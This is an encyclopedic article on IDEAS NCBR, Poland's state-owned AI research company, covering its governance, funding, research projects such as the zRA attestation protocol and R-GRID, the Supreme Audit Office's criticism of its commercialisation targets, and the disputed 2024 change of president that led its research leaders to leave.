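# IDEAS NCBR, Poland's state AI research company, and the 2024 dispute over its leadership

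## How the company was set up, governed and staffed

IDEAS NCBR was a state-owned artificial intelligence (AI) research company in Warsaw. The National Centre for Research and Development (NCBR), the Polish government agency that funds applied research, founded the company in December 2020 and was its only owner. The computer scientist Piotr Sankowski led it from 2021 until the autumn of 2024, when IDEAS NCBR (2024) announced that its supervisory board had chosen another president. Researchers protested, and by the end of February 2025 the research leaders had left. The government created a separate IDEAS Research Institute under Sankowski, and in December 2025 the old company merged into Akces NCBR, a sister company that helps start-ups bring research to market.

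The most detailed public account of the company is *Organizacja oraz funkcjonowanie Narodowego Centrum Badań i Rozwoju, a także powołanych spółek* (2026), an audit by Poland's Supreme Audit Office (NIK) of how NCBR organised itself, ran its funding programmes, and financed and supervised its companies. The audit covers January 2014 to the end of the inspection in 2025, and the current text includes changes that a NIK adjudicating panel ordered on 16 January 2026.

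### Why a funding agency wanted a company of its own

NCBR normally distributes funding. From 2014 to 2024 it signed about 9,500 funding agreements with Polish firms and research bodies, worth almost PLN 47 billion (a euro bought about 4.3 zlotys in late 2024), and it chose most recipients by competition. The case for the company began with doubts about that method. According to NIK, NCBR argued that Polish expertise in AI was scattered, that specialists might emigrate, and that fixed-term projects would not let knowledge build up, especially knowledge of how to work with business. In its press release on the launch, NCBR similarly said that Poland was not fully keeping up with the world in AI and that paying for research programmes might not be enough to change that. It wanted to bring more than 200 research and development staff into one company over several years.

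Sankowski gave a narrower diagnosis in an interview with Martyka, *Poland is facing challenges in the area of startups*, where he said the basic weakness was in doctoral training. Industry pays computer scientists far more than a doctorate does, often for equally interesting work, so few of them commit to research full-time. To address this, the company employed doctoral students itself, and by the time of the interview it had agreements with 11 doctoral schools. Under the letter of intent with IPPT PAN, an institute of the Polish Academy of Sciences, the two sides would pick candidates jointly, and the students would study at the doctoral school while doing their research at the company.

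Accounts of the founding differ by a few months because the company legally existed before it did any research. Its first reporting period began on 23 December 2020. A shareholder resolution on gov.pl, the Polish government's website, dates the appointment of the management board to 12 March 2021. Polish Science's *National Center for Research and Development creating AI company* (2021) reported the founding on 28 May. The first two research groups started in July.

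Sankowski was an associate professor at the University of Warsaw's Institute of Computer Science. According to gov.pl's *Professor Piotr Sankowski*, he received a doctorate in computer science in 2005, then a habilitation (the Polish qualification above the doctorate) and a second doctorate, in solid-state physics, in 2009. He researches the use of algorithms in economics, parallel algorithms for large data sets, and "learned" data structures, which use machine learning to predict where an item is stored. Martyka describes him as the first Pole to win four European Research Council grants, in 2010, 2015, 2017 and 2023. He had co-founded a spin-off company, MIM Solutions. At IDEAS NCBR he was both president and head of a research group, so any decision about the presidency also affected the research.

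### Who appointed and removed whom

NCBR held all the shares, so it alone made up the shareholders' meeting. A management board of one to three people, headed by the president, ran the company. There was no supervisory board until 16 November 2021, when NCBR amended the founding act to add one with three to five members. NCBR appointed the members and could dismiss them, but it did not fill the minimum three seats until 28 January 2022.

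The power to choose the president then moved back and forth. The dates in the table come from NIK.

| Period | Who appointed the president | Who could remove the president |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From 23 December 2020 | NCBR | NCBR |
| From 16 November 2021 | Supervisory board | Supervisory board |
| From 15 September 2022 | NCBR | NCBR |
| From 28 May 2024 | Supervisory board | Supervisory board or NCBR |

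When the supervisory board made an appointment, it first had to hold a qualification procedure, and it set the rules for each procedure by resolution. After 28 May 2024, NCBR could remove any member of the management board, as it could for four months in 2023.

When the presidency came up in the summer of 2024, the decision formally belonged to the supervisory board. NCBR, the company's owner, could not appoint a president directly, but it had picked the board's members and could dismiss both them and the president they chose. Under governance rules dating from 3 January 2022, the board was also supposed to agree management changes with NCBR before voting on them. NCBR therefore had a good deal of influence over the board's choice.

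Five people in turn headed NCBR, the company's owner, between the company's founding and March 2024, some of them only as acting directors. Oversight of NCBR passed from the science minister to the minister for regional development on 1 August 2022, and back again on 7 March 2024. NCBR took over appointing the company's president six weeks after the first transfer and gave up that role less than three months after the second.

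The Scientific Council was outside this chain of command. The shareholders' meeting created it on 1 July 2021, and IDEAS NCBR's *Who are we?* lists its tasks as giving opinions on research policy, the hiring of group leaders, the groups' results and the company's work in general. The same page also lists selecting scientific staff, which goes beyond giving opinions. The council's opinions may have been decisive in practice, but its formal role was advisory, and its listed tasks did not include choosing a president.

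Its members included Ran Canetti of Boston University, Marta Kwiatkowska of Oxford, Aleksander Mądry of MIT and Tim Roughgarden of Columbia (IDEAS NCBR, 2021). Marcin Żukowski, co-founder of the data company Snowflake, joined in October 2023. Sankowski told Martyka that the company had wanted most members to come from abroad, because Polish scientists too rarely measured their work against international standards.

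### A limited company without profits

NCBR expected from the start to keep funding the company. Article 151 §1 of Poland's Commercial Companies Code allows a limited company to be formed for any lawful purpose, and NCBR's director told the auditors that this purpose could therefore be scientific or social as well as commercial. He said IDEAS NCBR did not aim to make a profit on current operations.

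NCBR funded the company by paying in cash in exchange for shares, and any amount above the shares' nominal value went into the company's reserves. The company spent the cash on salaries, computing and research, recorded a loss, and waited for the next payment. By June 2025 NCBR had made seven payments. The design was weak because a company with little income of its own can plan only as far as its owner's next decision. In February 2024, when the science minister asked NCBR's companies not to start anything new that cost money, IDEAS NCBR had to delay recruiting three more group leaders.

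European Union rules on state aid also shaped the company. Its founding act defined it as an organisation for research and the spread of knowledge, with mainly non-economic work. Under EU rules, such work is chiefly education, independent research and the publication of results, and a government may fund it without the money counting as aid to a business. The founding act also listed commercialisation among the company's aims, meaning earning money from research through licences, sales or new companies. The law allows an organisation to pursue both aims. The main dispute about the company's results came to be over how much commercialisation NCBR was entitled to expect, and how soon.

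### Groups, teams and doctoral students

Two University of Warsaw computer scientists led the first research groups. Sankowski's group worked on algorithms and data structures. Stefan Dziembowski, a cryptographer known for work on physical attacks against cryptographic devices, led a group on blockchain and smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain). His group later broadened its scope to system security and data privacy. The company expected the groups to reach about 20 researchers (IDEAS NCBR, 2021).

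The company added a third group in 2022 and a fourth in 2023, expanding into machine learning and computer vision. Tomasz Trzciński's group worked on "zero-waste" machine learning, an attempt to reuse the computation and partial results that ordinary methods throw away.

In 2023 the company also set up seven independent teams, which were smaller than the groups and mostly did more applied work. Krzysztof Stereńczak's forestry team was developing navigation based on lidar, which measures distance with laser light. IDEAS NCBR (2024) reported that the team had taken this work to a support programme for technologies with both civilian and military uses. Karol Pieniący's team wanted to develop drones that could avoid obstacles and correct their flight without a human operator. Tomasz Michalak led a team on AI for security. Other teams covered robotics, psychiatric disorders, and graphs and networks.

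Staff numbers rose from 25 at the end of 2021 to 78 a year later and 163 at the end of 2023, then fell after the change of president. Of the 163 staff, 120 worked on the scientific side. Doctoral students were part of the growth, and IDEAS NCBR counted 18 new ones from six Polish universities by October 2023. The company was still short of the 200 researchers in NCBR's launch plan, but it had passed half that number in under three years.

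The company also hosted ELLIS Unit Warsaw, the first Polish branch of the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems, a network of AI research centres that assesses applicants' scientific standing before admitting them. Sankowski saw recruitment as the practical benefit, because membership let the company look for doctoral students across Europe.

Much of the research was basic machine learning. IDEAS NCBR reported that its researchers co-wrote a paper for NeurIPS 2023, one of the field's main conferences, on defending commercial models against people who copy them by sending large numbers of queries. In January 2024 the company presented MoE-Mamba, a language model design that combines Mamba with another existing architecture. It outperformed both Mamba alone and a comparable Transformer model.

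### zRA: proving that a device is sound

Some of the company's work fell between theory and practical use, including a cryptographic protocol from Dziembowski's group. Shahriar Ebrahimi and Parisa Hassanizadeh presented the protocol in early 2024 at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium in San Diego.

Remote attestation is the problem of how a distant device, such as a factory sensor, can prove that nobody has tampered with its software. In the usual method, the manufacturer sends the device a random number, called a challenge. Protected code on the device combines the challenge with a measurement of the device's memory and sends back a response. The manufacturer knows what the memory should contain, so it can work out the correct response and check for a match. But only someone who has this confidential information can check the response, and a trusted server has to stay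 online for as long as the devices are in use.

Ebrahimi and Hassanizadeh, in *From Interaction to Independence*, moved the manufacturer's part of the work to the beginning. Their protocol, zRA, has four phases.

1. Setup. The manufacturer draws up a secret list of future challenges and calculates the correct response of every device to each one. It then computes H(pk, r, c), where pk is the device's public key, r the response, c the challenge and H a hash function, which turns any input into a short fingerprint that nobody can feasibly reverse. The fingerprints go into a Merkle tree: the manufacturer hashes them in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one value is left, the root. Each device has its own tree, and the roots of these trees become the leaves of a single larger one. The manufacturer publishes the final root.
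2. Challenge. At regular intervals the manufacturer publishes the next challenge on a blockchain. All devices use the same one.
3. Attestation. The device reads the challenge c and computes its response r. It then produces a zkSNARK, a short proof that a statement is true which does not disclose the secret behind it. Here the statement is: "I know an r such that H(pk, r, c) is a leaf of the tree with this root." The device signs the proof and publishes it.
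4. Verification. Anyone can now check that the proof is valid, that the signature belongs to the device with key pk, that the manufacturer issued the root, and that the challenge is the latest one.

A proof fails if it contains an old challenge or another device's key. If an attacker has altered the software, the protected code measures the altered memory and the response no longer matches any leaf. This assumes that the protected code itself is intact. Ebrahimi and Hassanizadeh did not analyze physical tampering with the hardware.

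The number of devices times the number of attestations per device cannot exceed 2^h, where h is the tree's height. A tree of height 40 is enough for a million devices to attest a million times each. The proof stays at about 800 bytes whatever the height, and checking it takes less than a millisecond.

Producing the proof takes the most computation. At height 40, it took about 0.8 seconds on a laptop but 26 seconds on a Raspberry Pi Zero 2W, a cheap single-board computer much closer to what a sensor would contain. SCRAPS, an earlier protocol that relies on a trusted intermediary, needed about one second on a small microcontroller. So zRA reduces the work for the manufacturer and the verifier but increases it for the device, which often has the least power to spare. Another weakness is that the list of challenges could leak. A device could then prepare its answers in advance, and the manufacturer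 would have to repeat the setup. Ebrahimi and Hassanizadeh suggested splitting the list among several parties so that no single one could reveal it.

Later work exposed two further gaps in zRA. Because each proof displays the device's public key, an outsider can follow a device from one attestation to the next. And because all devices share one tree, the manufacturer cannot add a new device without contacting the existing ones. *PIRANHAS* (Hofmann, Lehwalder and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Ebrahimi and Hassanizadeh, closed both gaps by giving each device its own signed record and hiding which record a proof refers to. It also extended the method to swarms of devices and cut the time for a single proof on a laptop to about 0.3 seconds, though on a different machine. Other researchers were building on zRA within two years, which is a reasonable sign of its scientific value,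 but it still exists only as a prototype and a series of papers.

### R-GRID: protecting power grids

R-GRID was closer to a specific customer's need. Russian attacks on Ukraine's electricity system had shown how much damage the loss of a few components can do, and no operator can protect every part of a grid. The project aimed to build a simulator that would model attacks on a grid, identify the components whose failure would do the most harm, and suggest where to put limited protection.

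NATO's Science for Peace and Security Programme paid for the R-GRID project. IDEAS NCBR (2024) named three partners: the Polish Association for National Security, the Ukrainian Institute for the Future and Laurea University of Applied Sciences in Finland. Michalak was one of the project's co-directors. The Ukrainian institute contributed its knowledge of real attacks. According to Defence24's *R-GRID vs blackouts*, IDEAS NCBR was responsible for the models and algorithms. Laurea's *R-GRID* gives the project's dates as May 2024 to June 2026. IDEAS NCBR ceased to exist six months before that end date.

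## Costs, results and the dispute over commercialisation

In the autumn of 2024, after researchers had questioned the change of president, a deputy science minister said the company had lost PLN 28 million in 2023 and had brought in very little revenue. TVP World, the English-language channel of Polish public television, reported the remark and the reply from many scientists that the company existed to do long-term research rather than to make a profit.

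Poland's Supreme Audit Office (NIK) puts IDEAS NCBR's 2023 loss at PLN 29 million, almost exactly what the company spent that year. Losses were also close to spending in the other years.

| Year | Operating costs (PLN million) | Costs as a share of the year's final budget | Loss (PLN million) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 2.5 | 56% | 2.6 |
| 2022 | 10.6 | 71% | 9.9 |
| 2023 | 29.0 | 87% | 29.0 |
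| 2024 | 35.0 | 83% | 34.9 |

The company reported losses because NCBR funded it with capital contributions, which do not count as revenue. If NCBR had paid the same sums as an annual operating grant, the company could have done the same work and reported no loss. The losses are therefore a fair measure of how much the company spent, but they do not show whether it spent the money well.

NCBR had also planned for losses. The company's July 2023 plan assumed annual losses of PLN 40 million to PLN 81.3 million from 2023 to 2028. Losses in 2023 and 2024 were below PLN 40 million a year, probably because the company grew more slowly than planned. Its operating costs had reached PLN 83.5 million by the end of March 2025, and NCBR had paid in PLN 85 million by June 2025.

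The remark about revenue is better supported. In 2023 the company's loss was slightly larger than its operating costs, so whatever it earned did not visibly reduce the loss.

NIK gives three different totals for the public money NCBR ultimately meant to spend (PLN 394 million, PLN 407 million and PLN 428 million), and its notes on the components do not add up. The lowest total is the easiest to reconstruct. The July 2023 plan put costs for 2023–2028 at PLN 469.3 million and income from grants and commercialisation at PLN 75.4 million, which left PLN 393.9 million for NCBR to pay. Adding the company's operating costs for 2021 and 2022 gives PLN 407 million. The auditors' summary uses PLN 428 million without itemising it.

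### What the company produced

The company's researchers produced 12 papers in 2022, 49 in 2023 and roughly 70 in 2024, about 130 in all. Of the 2024 papers, 37 date from the second half of the year, when the dispute over the presidency was under way. The company reached only 64% of its target for publications and conferences, but it hired all the postdoctoral researchers, doctoral students and interns it had planned for. By the third quarter of 2024 it had 42% of the computing capacity it wanted.

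Income from outside NCBR came to PLN 7.6 million by the end of 2024, or 87% of the plan, although the company beat its target for 2024 itself. But it had trouble winning large grants. It applied for outside funding 47 times, asking for PLN 161.4 million. Funders rejected 26 of the applications, worth PLN 146.1 million, or about 90% of the amount requested. Two of the rejected bids made up more than half of that sum, one for PLN 57 million from an EU programme for countries with weaker research systems and the other for PLN 29.9 million from the Foundation for Polish Science. The 21 applications that funders did not reject were worth about PLN 730,000 each on average.

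The plan assumed that yearly income from grants and commercialisation would grow from PLN 2.1 million in 2023 to PLN 17.3 million in 2028. The company had collected PLN 7.6 million by the end of 2024, so it still had to bring in almost PLN 68 million over the next four years. That amount could hardly have come from small grants.

IDEAS NCBR had not commercialised any of its research. NIK criticised NCBR heavily for this, though NCBR's ordinary funding had a poor record too. NCBR had put more than PLN 24 billion into projects under the Smart Growth Operational Programme, an EU-backed scheme. By the end of 2023, firms had used or commercialised between 10% and 40% of the planned number of results from these projects, and revenue from those results was between 1% and 17% of the plan. Most of these projects had gone through the competitions that IDEAS NCBR was supposed to improve on, so the company's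 lack of commercial results after four years was disappointing but not unusual.

### Two targets out of 26

NCBR wrote two plans for the company, with quite different goals. The first, from November 2020, covered five years, in which the company would grant at least two licences, create five start-ups, form two joint research groups with industry and document 25 cases in which its work had affected the Polish economy. Yearly revenue from commercialisation and other business would rise from PLN 100,000 in 2022 to PLN 3.6 million in 2025. The plan listed among its strengths an end to research that is never put to use.

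According to NIK, by July 2023 the company had made no progress on the licences, the start-ups or the 25 cases, and had not finished setting up the joint groups. The auditors also reported no progress on another target, a planned government think tank on AI, although the July 2023 plan listed it as 15% complete.

NCBR then replaced the old indicators with 26 new ones. Two of them concerned commercial results:

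- three full deployments of AI solutions developed at the company, by the end of 2028;
- at least PLN 3 million from selling licences or from spin-out companies, by the same date.

The auditors' summary put the minimum required revenue from commercialisation at 0.7% of planned costs, or PLN 3 million out of PLN 428 million. Measured against the PLN 393.9 million for 2023–2028, the share is 0.76%. In its first plan, NCBR had expected more from commercialisation in 2025 alone than it now required in total by 2028. The 0.7% excludes grants, which together with commercialisation were to cover about 16% of costs. Nearly all of that 16% would have had to come from grants.

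The other 24 indicators covered such things as setting up research groups, publishing papers, attending conferences, running a research incubator and securing computing power. The company could have met all of them without anyone outside it using its work. This partly happened in 2024, when the company reported 100% on its goals of establishing itself in European and world AI research and hiring young researchers, but deployed nothing.

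Even full success on all 26 would have left most of the company out of commercialisation. The plan foresaw eight research groups and ten independent teams by 2028, and 271 staff. Three of those 18 units could have produced the three deployments, and the other 15 would have had no obligation to deploy anything.

The PLN 3 million target was also worded so loosely that the company could count the estimated value of spin-out shares it had not yet sold and might never sell. If the company put cash into a new spin-out to pay for the spin-out's bookkeeping, that cash could raise the valuation and so count as income from research. NCBR told the auditors that it would count only completed sales, but the description of the indicator did not include this restriction.

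NCBR is more responsible for these targets than the researchers are. Two committees of NCBR's Council, which reviews its plans, gave favourable opinions on the new plan, and the full Council then approved it after a discussion with the company's president. The plan described the company as closer to a research institute than to a research and development centre. If the government wanted products from the company, it should have objected then or changed the plan.

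### Was the company supposed to do basic research?

NIK argued that NCBR had no right to set commercial targets this low. The act governing NCBR lets it create companies to commercialise research, put results into use or fund applied research, and makes no provision for companies that do research for other purposes. The founding deed gave the company five of NCBR's statutory tasks, four of which concerned development work, applied research, commercialisation or private investment in research. The fifth was developing scientific staff, which the auditors took to mean training people whose research the economy can use. They added that universities all over Poland already do basic research, so a company owned by NCBR ought to offer something different.

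Jerzy Małachowski, who took charge of NCBR in March 2024 and inherited the plan, defended it. He said the company had concentrated on basic research, which takes 10 to 15 years to reach development work and patent applications and about ten more to reach the market and make a first profit, or 20 to 25 years on average in any field. He also said NCBR had set up the company because demand for AI specialists had risen during the COVID-19 pandemic, many were leaving the country, and NCBR expected the teaching of AI to get worse. He thought NCBR should judge the company by the scientists it trained, its publications and conferences, and its joint projects with business. Finding projects that were nearly ready for the market was the job of Akces NCBR.

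The auditors based their answer mainly on NCBR's own 2020 plan. Under that plan, the company was to focus on technologies that might become crucial within three to five years, and the 25 economic effects were due within five. Only 20% of the groups were to do basic research, a percentage NCBR dropped in 2023 without replacing it. Małachowski had himself said that a research project could last just a few months, so some results should have come well before 20 years. If the company had done only basic research, then in four years it had not started the applied work set out in its founding deed.

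NIK has the better case on the company's purpose. The deed names commercialisation, and the EU state aid rules, which Małachowski also cited, did not prevent it. The July 2023 plan stated that income from commercialisation would still count as non-economic activity if the company reinvested the profits in its main work.

The figure of 20 to 25 years is a weak defence for an AI research company. The first part of it rests on American data, and Małachowski applied it to every field. Software needs no factory and usually no clinical trial, so an AI method can reach users much faster than a drug. He was also defending a plan that promised three deployments within about five years. If he was right about the timescale, that promise was unrealistic, and so were the 25 effects on the economy in the 2020 plan.

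The 2020 plan shows what NCBR promised, which matters for accountability, but it proves less than the auditors wanted because it is poor evidence of what a new research company could deliver in five years. It was a forecast written before the company had any research groups, and by mid-2023 the company had made no progress on most of the commercial targets, which suggests that the plan was far too optimistic. The plan also supports Małachowski in one respect, because it made training scientists part of the company's purpose from the beginning. Its main aim was to raise Poland's research and innovation capacity in AI, and one of its three specific aims was to improve researchers' skills.

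Both sides also exaggerated how basic the research was. The forestry and drone teams had practical aims, and so did R-GRID, which IDEAS NCBR announced in April 2024. None of this was a product yet, but it was applied research, and NCBR could have tracked its progress.

The auditors' most useful point therefore concerns the stages between a paper and a product. If development takes a long time, a funder has more reason to set milestones, such as a prototype that an outside partner has tested. The 2023 plan had no such milestones, and it did not specify what the company intended to build or how mature a project should be when the company took it on. NCBR could have accepted a wait of many years for revenue and still asked each applied team to show that it was getting closer to a user.

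It is less clear that the weak targets caused the lack of commercial results. NIK wrote in its detailed findings that they "may have" kept the company from focusing on deployment, but in its overall assessment it stated that they had. The plan had been in force for only seven months when a government request held up much of the company's new work.

### The spending freeze and NCBR's own audit

The science minister asked for the halt to new spending on 13 February 2024, and NCBR passed the request on to its companies on 26 February. The education and science ministry had already told NCBR in October 2023 to stop planning to fund its companies from the 2024 state grant. NCBR later said it had interpreted the restrictions in these letters cautiously and kept spending on the companies as low as it could until the matter was settled. A ministry official told the auditors that the February request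 covered only new tasks, so work already in progress could have continued.

Money for the company came through fairly quickly. On 7 March NCBR asked for permission to pay in more capital. It repeated the request a week later and received the minister's consent on 15 March. The ban on new commitments did more harm than the wait for money. The company stopped preparing the three deployments and did not build the team it needed for them. It also put off creating at least two more independent teams, recruited no new doctoral students and did not open its incubator. Later in the year the research leaders began to leave, and most of this work never resumed.

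So the government had helped to block deployments that it could later criticise the company for not making. That is a fair complaint about 2024, but it does not answer the deputy minister's remark about 2023 or explain why the company had made so little progress on the 2020 plan's commercial targets by July 2023. However, the deployments were not due until the end of 2028, and the company could have recovered from losing a few months early in 2024 if the research teams had stayed.

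NCBR was meanwhile inspecting the company for the first time. As owner, it could have done so from the start, but it did not in 2021, 2022 or 2023. In an audit finished in April 2024, NCBR found little progress towards stable long-term funding. It also warned that commercialisation could cost several times more than it brought in, and concluded that the company should present plans for earning income from it in the coming years. A smaller finding concerned a former NCBR director, whom the company had billed PLN 22,000 for using a flat between November 2022 and February 2023. The company later sued for the money.

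The April audit did not examine the assumptions on which NCBR had launched the company. The July 2023 plan stayed in force, with the same two commercial targets. In December 2024, under its new president, the company adopted a commercialisation strategy that gave independent teams up to five years to deliver a finished product but set no new indicators. NIK eventually recommended that NCBR measure commercialisation directly, for the company or any successor, and set a target in proportion to the public money involved.

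## The change of president and the departure of the research leaders

Sankowski's term as president ended in mid-2024, a few months after a change of government had brought new people to NCBR. Donald Tusk's coalition took office in December 2023, replacing the Law and Justice party, which had governed for eight years and was in power when NCBR founded the company. In March 2024 the science ministry regained oversight of NCBR, and Jerzy Małachowski took charge of the agency. The new government had reasons to want changes at NCBR. NIK refers to a crisis in the public image of NCBR and its companies in 2023, and the new science minister, Dariusz Wieczorek, later said that audits had found the agency working poorly.

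Sankowski's term ran out, he applied for another, and the supervisory board appointed the other candidate, though people often call this a dismissal. According to NIK, his mandate expired on 28 June 2024, his term ended on 30 June, and his successor took over on 1 October. A vice-president ran the company in between. TVP World dated his replacement to June, but only his term ended then.

NIK criticised NCBR for the three months without a president. Małachowski replied that the management board needed only one member, that the vice-president had full powers, and that a supervisory board needs time for the formal steps. This may be legally correct, but the end of a fixed term is predictable, and the supervisory board did not advertise the post until three weeks after the mandate had expired.

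### The two candidates

The board published its notice on 19 July. Two people applied, Sankowski and Grzegorz Borowik, as IDEAS NCBR (2024) later reported.

Borowik was a professor at NASK, a state research institute known for its cybersecurity work, where he headed the department that applies AI to that field. He held a habilitation in technical computer science and telecommunications and had written or co-written more than a hundred publications. He had done postdoctoral internships in Auckland and Las Vegas and taken part in a science ministry training programme for innovators at Berkeley. He was also a vice-dean overseeing computer science at the Helena Chodkowska University of Technology and Commerce in Warsaw, a post he gave up to become president.

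Sankowski had the stronger research record, with several European Research Council (ERC) grants, and he had built the company from nothing. The case against him was that none of the company's research had reached the market under his leadership, and a board that wanted products sooner could reasonably have looked for someone else. However, IDEAS NCBR called Borowik a "scientist and entrepreneur" without naming any business he had run or product he had brought to market, and it gave no reasons for the board's choice.

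### From the questions to the vote

On 9 September the board set the interview questions and scoring criteria. The questions covered topics such as the candidates' vision for the company and their experience of leading a team and changing an organisation. None dealt with how a new president would work with the research leaders and the Scientific Council. The board's chair at the time later testified to NIK that Małachowski had known the questions and altered them, though not on this point.

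On 20 September, Małachowski received emails warning that six of the leaders of the company's 11 groups and teams, and five of the eight members of the Scientific Council, saw no possibility of continuing to work with the company if the board chose the other candidate over Sankowski. The emails had been gathered and sent within one day. NCBR also knew that Sankowski's group might leave with him.

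The chair resigned from the board on 23 September, two days before the decision. NIK does not give his reason. He had earlier required the board to record the points it awarded for each topic and answer.

Because the board had to agree management changes with NCBR, it first proposed to the agency a secret vote on two resolutions, one for each candidate. An NCBR lawyer approved this method. On 25 September NCBR confirmed that the board should go ahead and appoint a president. The board voted the same day, and Borowik won the required majority. Sankowski and the company signed an agreement ending his employment contract on 26 September.

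So NCBR took part before the vote, but the exchange NIK describes was about procedure. NIK does not mention any discussion in that exchange of the warning Małachowski had received five days earlier.

### Missing scores and an unsigned warning

NIK found that the board's minutes of the procedure contained no assessment of the candidates, although the governance rules required one, and no scores, ranking or reasons. Nobody had minuted or recorded the interviews. NCBR saw nothing irregular in this, but NIK concluded that leaving out the assessment and scores had made the appointment less transparent.

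Małachowski told the auditors that the law and the company's founding act left the selection criteria to the supervisory board. He also said that each member had chosen based on points they had awarded individually. If so, the scores existed at some stage, and the board could easily have included them in the minutes.

He also questioned the form of the warning, which had reached him as an unsigned Word document with scanned emails in no particular order. NIK replied that the document named four former members of the Scientific Council at the end, and that the emails had gone to and from the addresses of research leaders and former council members. It added that if NCBR doubted they were genuine, it should have checked before the vote. The council's term had run out on 1 July and NCBR had not renewed it, so by September the company had no working scientific body to submit a formal opinion.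 This may partly explain why the warning was so informal.

NIK argued that NCBR could have prevented the departures by considering the warning when the candidate was chosen. This is probably true, but if a threat to resign can decide a competition, a president with loyal staff can hardly lose one, a problem the auditors did not discuss. NCBR could have taken the warning seriously without guaranteeing Sankowski the job. For example, the board could have asked both candidates how they would keep the teams, or NCBR could have found replacements in advance. NIK also suggested an orderly replacement of the leaders, which is easier to defend. When the auditors asked whether NCBR had considered the consequences of a change of president, Małachowski answered only that the old mandate had expired and that the competition was meant to choose a president.

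### Letters to the government

The protests coincided with a campaign for more science funding, and some people took part in both. On 29 September, 45 holders of ERC grants wrote to Tusk and Wieczorek. *List otwarty laureatów ERC w sprawie Narodowego Centrum Nauki* (Alexandrowicz, Bogdziewicz and colleagues, 2024) asked for an extra PLN 300 million in 2025 for the National Science Centre, a separate agency that funds basic research. The letter did not mention IDEAS NCBR, but it is easy to mistake for a protest about the presidency because it appeared four days after the vote and both Sankowski and Dziembowski signed it.

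ERC grant holders made a separate appeal about Sankowski. TVP World reported that they were among the researchers who questioned the science ministry about the change of president.

On 3 October, 41 people who had received research awards or scholarships from the weekly *Polityka* supported that appeal in their own letter to Tusk and Wieczorek (Ciemerych-Litwinienko, Dragan and Drobniak 2024). Most of the letter was about the National Science Centre, but the signatories also objected to the decision not to give Sankowski another term and asked the two men to explain and withdraw it. They called his departure a bad sign for anyone who wanted a scientific career in Poland. Most of them worked outside computer science, in fields such as biology, psychology, economics and history, so the letter is good evidence of wider concern among academics but not an expert judgement on the company's research.

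A group of AI researchers and enthusiasts also wrote to the prime minister and asked him to explain the personnel changes at the company. The management of Instytut Sobieskiego, a Polish think tank, supported their letter in a short statement, *Zarząd IS popiera petycję*.

PIIT (2024), the Polish chamber of information technology and telecommunications, joined the criticism on 4 October with a letter to Wieczorek, digital affairs minister Krzysztof Gawkowski, Gawkowski's deputy Dariusz Standerski and four senior members of the parliamentary committee on digital affairs. The government had promised Sankowski a new institute the day before. PIIT welcomed this but said the problem should never have arisen. It saw both the crisis and the removal of Alicja Bachmatiuk from the Łukasiewicz Research Network, a group of state research institutes, as worrying signs that merit was coming to matter less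 in how the government ran major research bodies. It asked for transparent decisions and for plans that would outlast short-term political interests.

The funding campaign achieved much of its aim, but the decision about the presidency stood. Alexandrowicz, Chacińska and colleagues (2024) declared their separate petition, *List otwarty do Prezesa Rady Ministrów w sprawie Narodowego Centrum Nauki*, a success on 29 November. Tusk had announced PLN 500 million in bonds for the National Science Centre over two years, and ministers had found another PLN 100 million in the budget.

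### Was it a political choice?

The science ministry defended the appointment as the result of a "competitive and transparent qualification procedure", according to TVP World. It was competitive in that the board advertised the post and considered two candidates, but it is much harder to call transparent, because the board's minutes recorded no scores or reasons. On 3 October Wieczorek himself said of NCBR that "there are no transparent procedures, no clear criteria". He was talking about the agency in general, including how it selected experts, but NCBR had also approved the board's voting method and found no fault with its minutes.

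The evidence that the choice was political is circumstantial. A new government had taken over, the science ministry oversaw NCBR, and NCBR could appoint and dismiss board members. According to the former chair, Małachowski had also changed the interview questions. But NIK does not report that he or any minister told the board to choose Borowik, and it does not accuse anyone of political interference.

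NCBR's companies had also changed their leaders often before Tusk took office. NIK found that NCBR or its companies' boards removed 12 supervisory board members and four management board members between February 2018 and November 2023. NCBR formally approved the work of most of them afterwards, so losing such a post without any finding of poor work was fairly normal under the previous government too. At IDEAS NCBR, 14 people served on a supervisory board of three to five members between May 2022 and April 2025, and NCBR dismissed five of the ten who had left by then.

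Full scores would have let outsiders check whether Borowik had done better on the published criteria, though they would not have ruled out political influence. Without them, neither the ministry nor the critics can show whether he won on merit. The board is mainly responsible for this, along with NCBR, which accepted the minutes as they were.

### Five months of departures

After the vote, Sankowski told Polish media that all the team leaders were outraged. Only six had joined the warning of 20 September, but all the team leaders eventually left. NIK dates their resignations from 2 October 2024 to 28 February 2025. Those who left included the temporary head of the group Sankowski had led until 3 October.

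Most of the research leaders seem to have left gradually, although TVP World wrote of mass resignations when Sankowski was replaced. Małachowski said the leaders' requests to end their contracts only began to arrive in late November and early December. Some research also continued through the autumn. In late October, IDEAS NCBR announced a prototype of the R-GRID simulator, and Krzysztof Stereńczak's forestry team was still representing the company at an event.

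NIK does not name the leaders or their new employers. Sankowski's next post is well documented because the government had chosen him to lead the new institute. The company also lost its most senior academics. In August, during the competition, IDEAS NCBR (2024) had congratulated Tomasz Trzciński on becoming its third full professor, after Dziembowski and Stereńczak. All three led groups or teams, so by NIK's account none of them was still leading research there at the end of February.

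The company was late in trying to keep its people. The supervisory board asked the management what risks Sankowski's planned departure posed and what it had done about them. The management replied on 2 October that members of his group might leave, since their research was tied to him. It hoped to work with him again, and would otherwise look for a new group leader. On 18 November, almost two months after the warning, the management held a meeting about the company's future. It invited the group leaders, and Małachowski and a deputy science minister attended.

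The auditors also asked whether NCBR had tried to keep the leaders or Sankowski, and whether any failure to do so was connected with the institute that ministers had announced on 3 October. Małachowski described the contract agreement, the hope of working with Sankowski again and the November meeting, but did not address the possible connection. The leaders first threatened to leave 13 days before the announcement, so the announcement cannot have prompted the threat. The new institute may still have made leaving easier by giving them somewhere to go, and may have given NCBR less reason to try to keep them. NIK reached no conclusion about whether there was a connection.

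All members of the Scientific Council resigned after their term had lapsed, according to the management's report for 2024, and they were not replaced. The company's founding act provided for a council, and no other body could carry out its tasks, which included approving new group leaders and giving the opinions needed to set up joint research groups with outside partners. Małachowski said the council was only advisory and that the company had not needed it after 1 July. NIK pointed out that researchers had continued to publish in the second half of 2024, so there was still work for the council to assess. In December the management decided against renewing the council because it was planning to restructure the company. In February it suggested that a council of entrepreneurs would better suit a more commercial company.

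Staff numbers fell fastest in early 2025.

| Date | All staff | Scientific staff | Scientific posts (full-time equivalent) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End of 2023 | 163 | 120 | 100.8 |
| End of 2024 | 135 | 93 | 85 |
| End of March 2025 | 90 | 54 | 52 |

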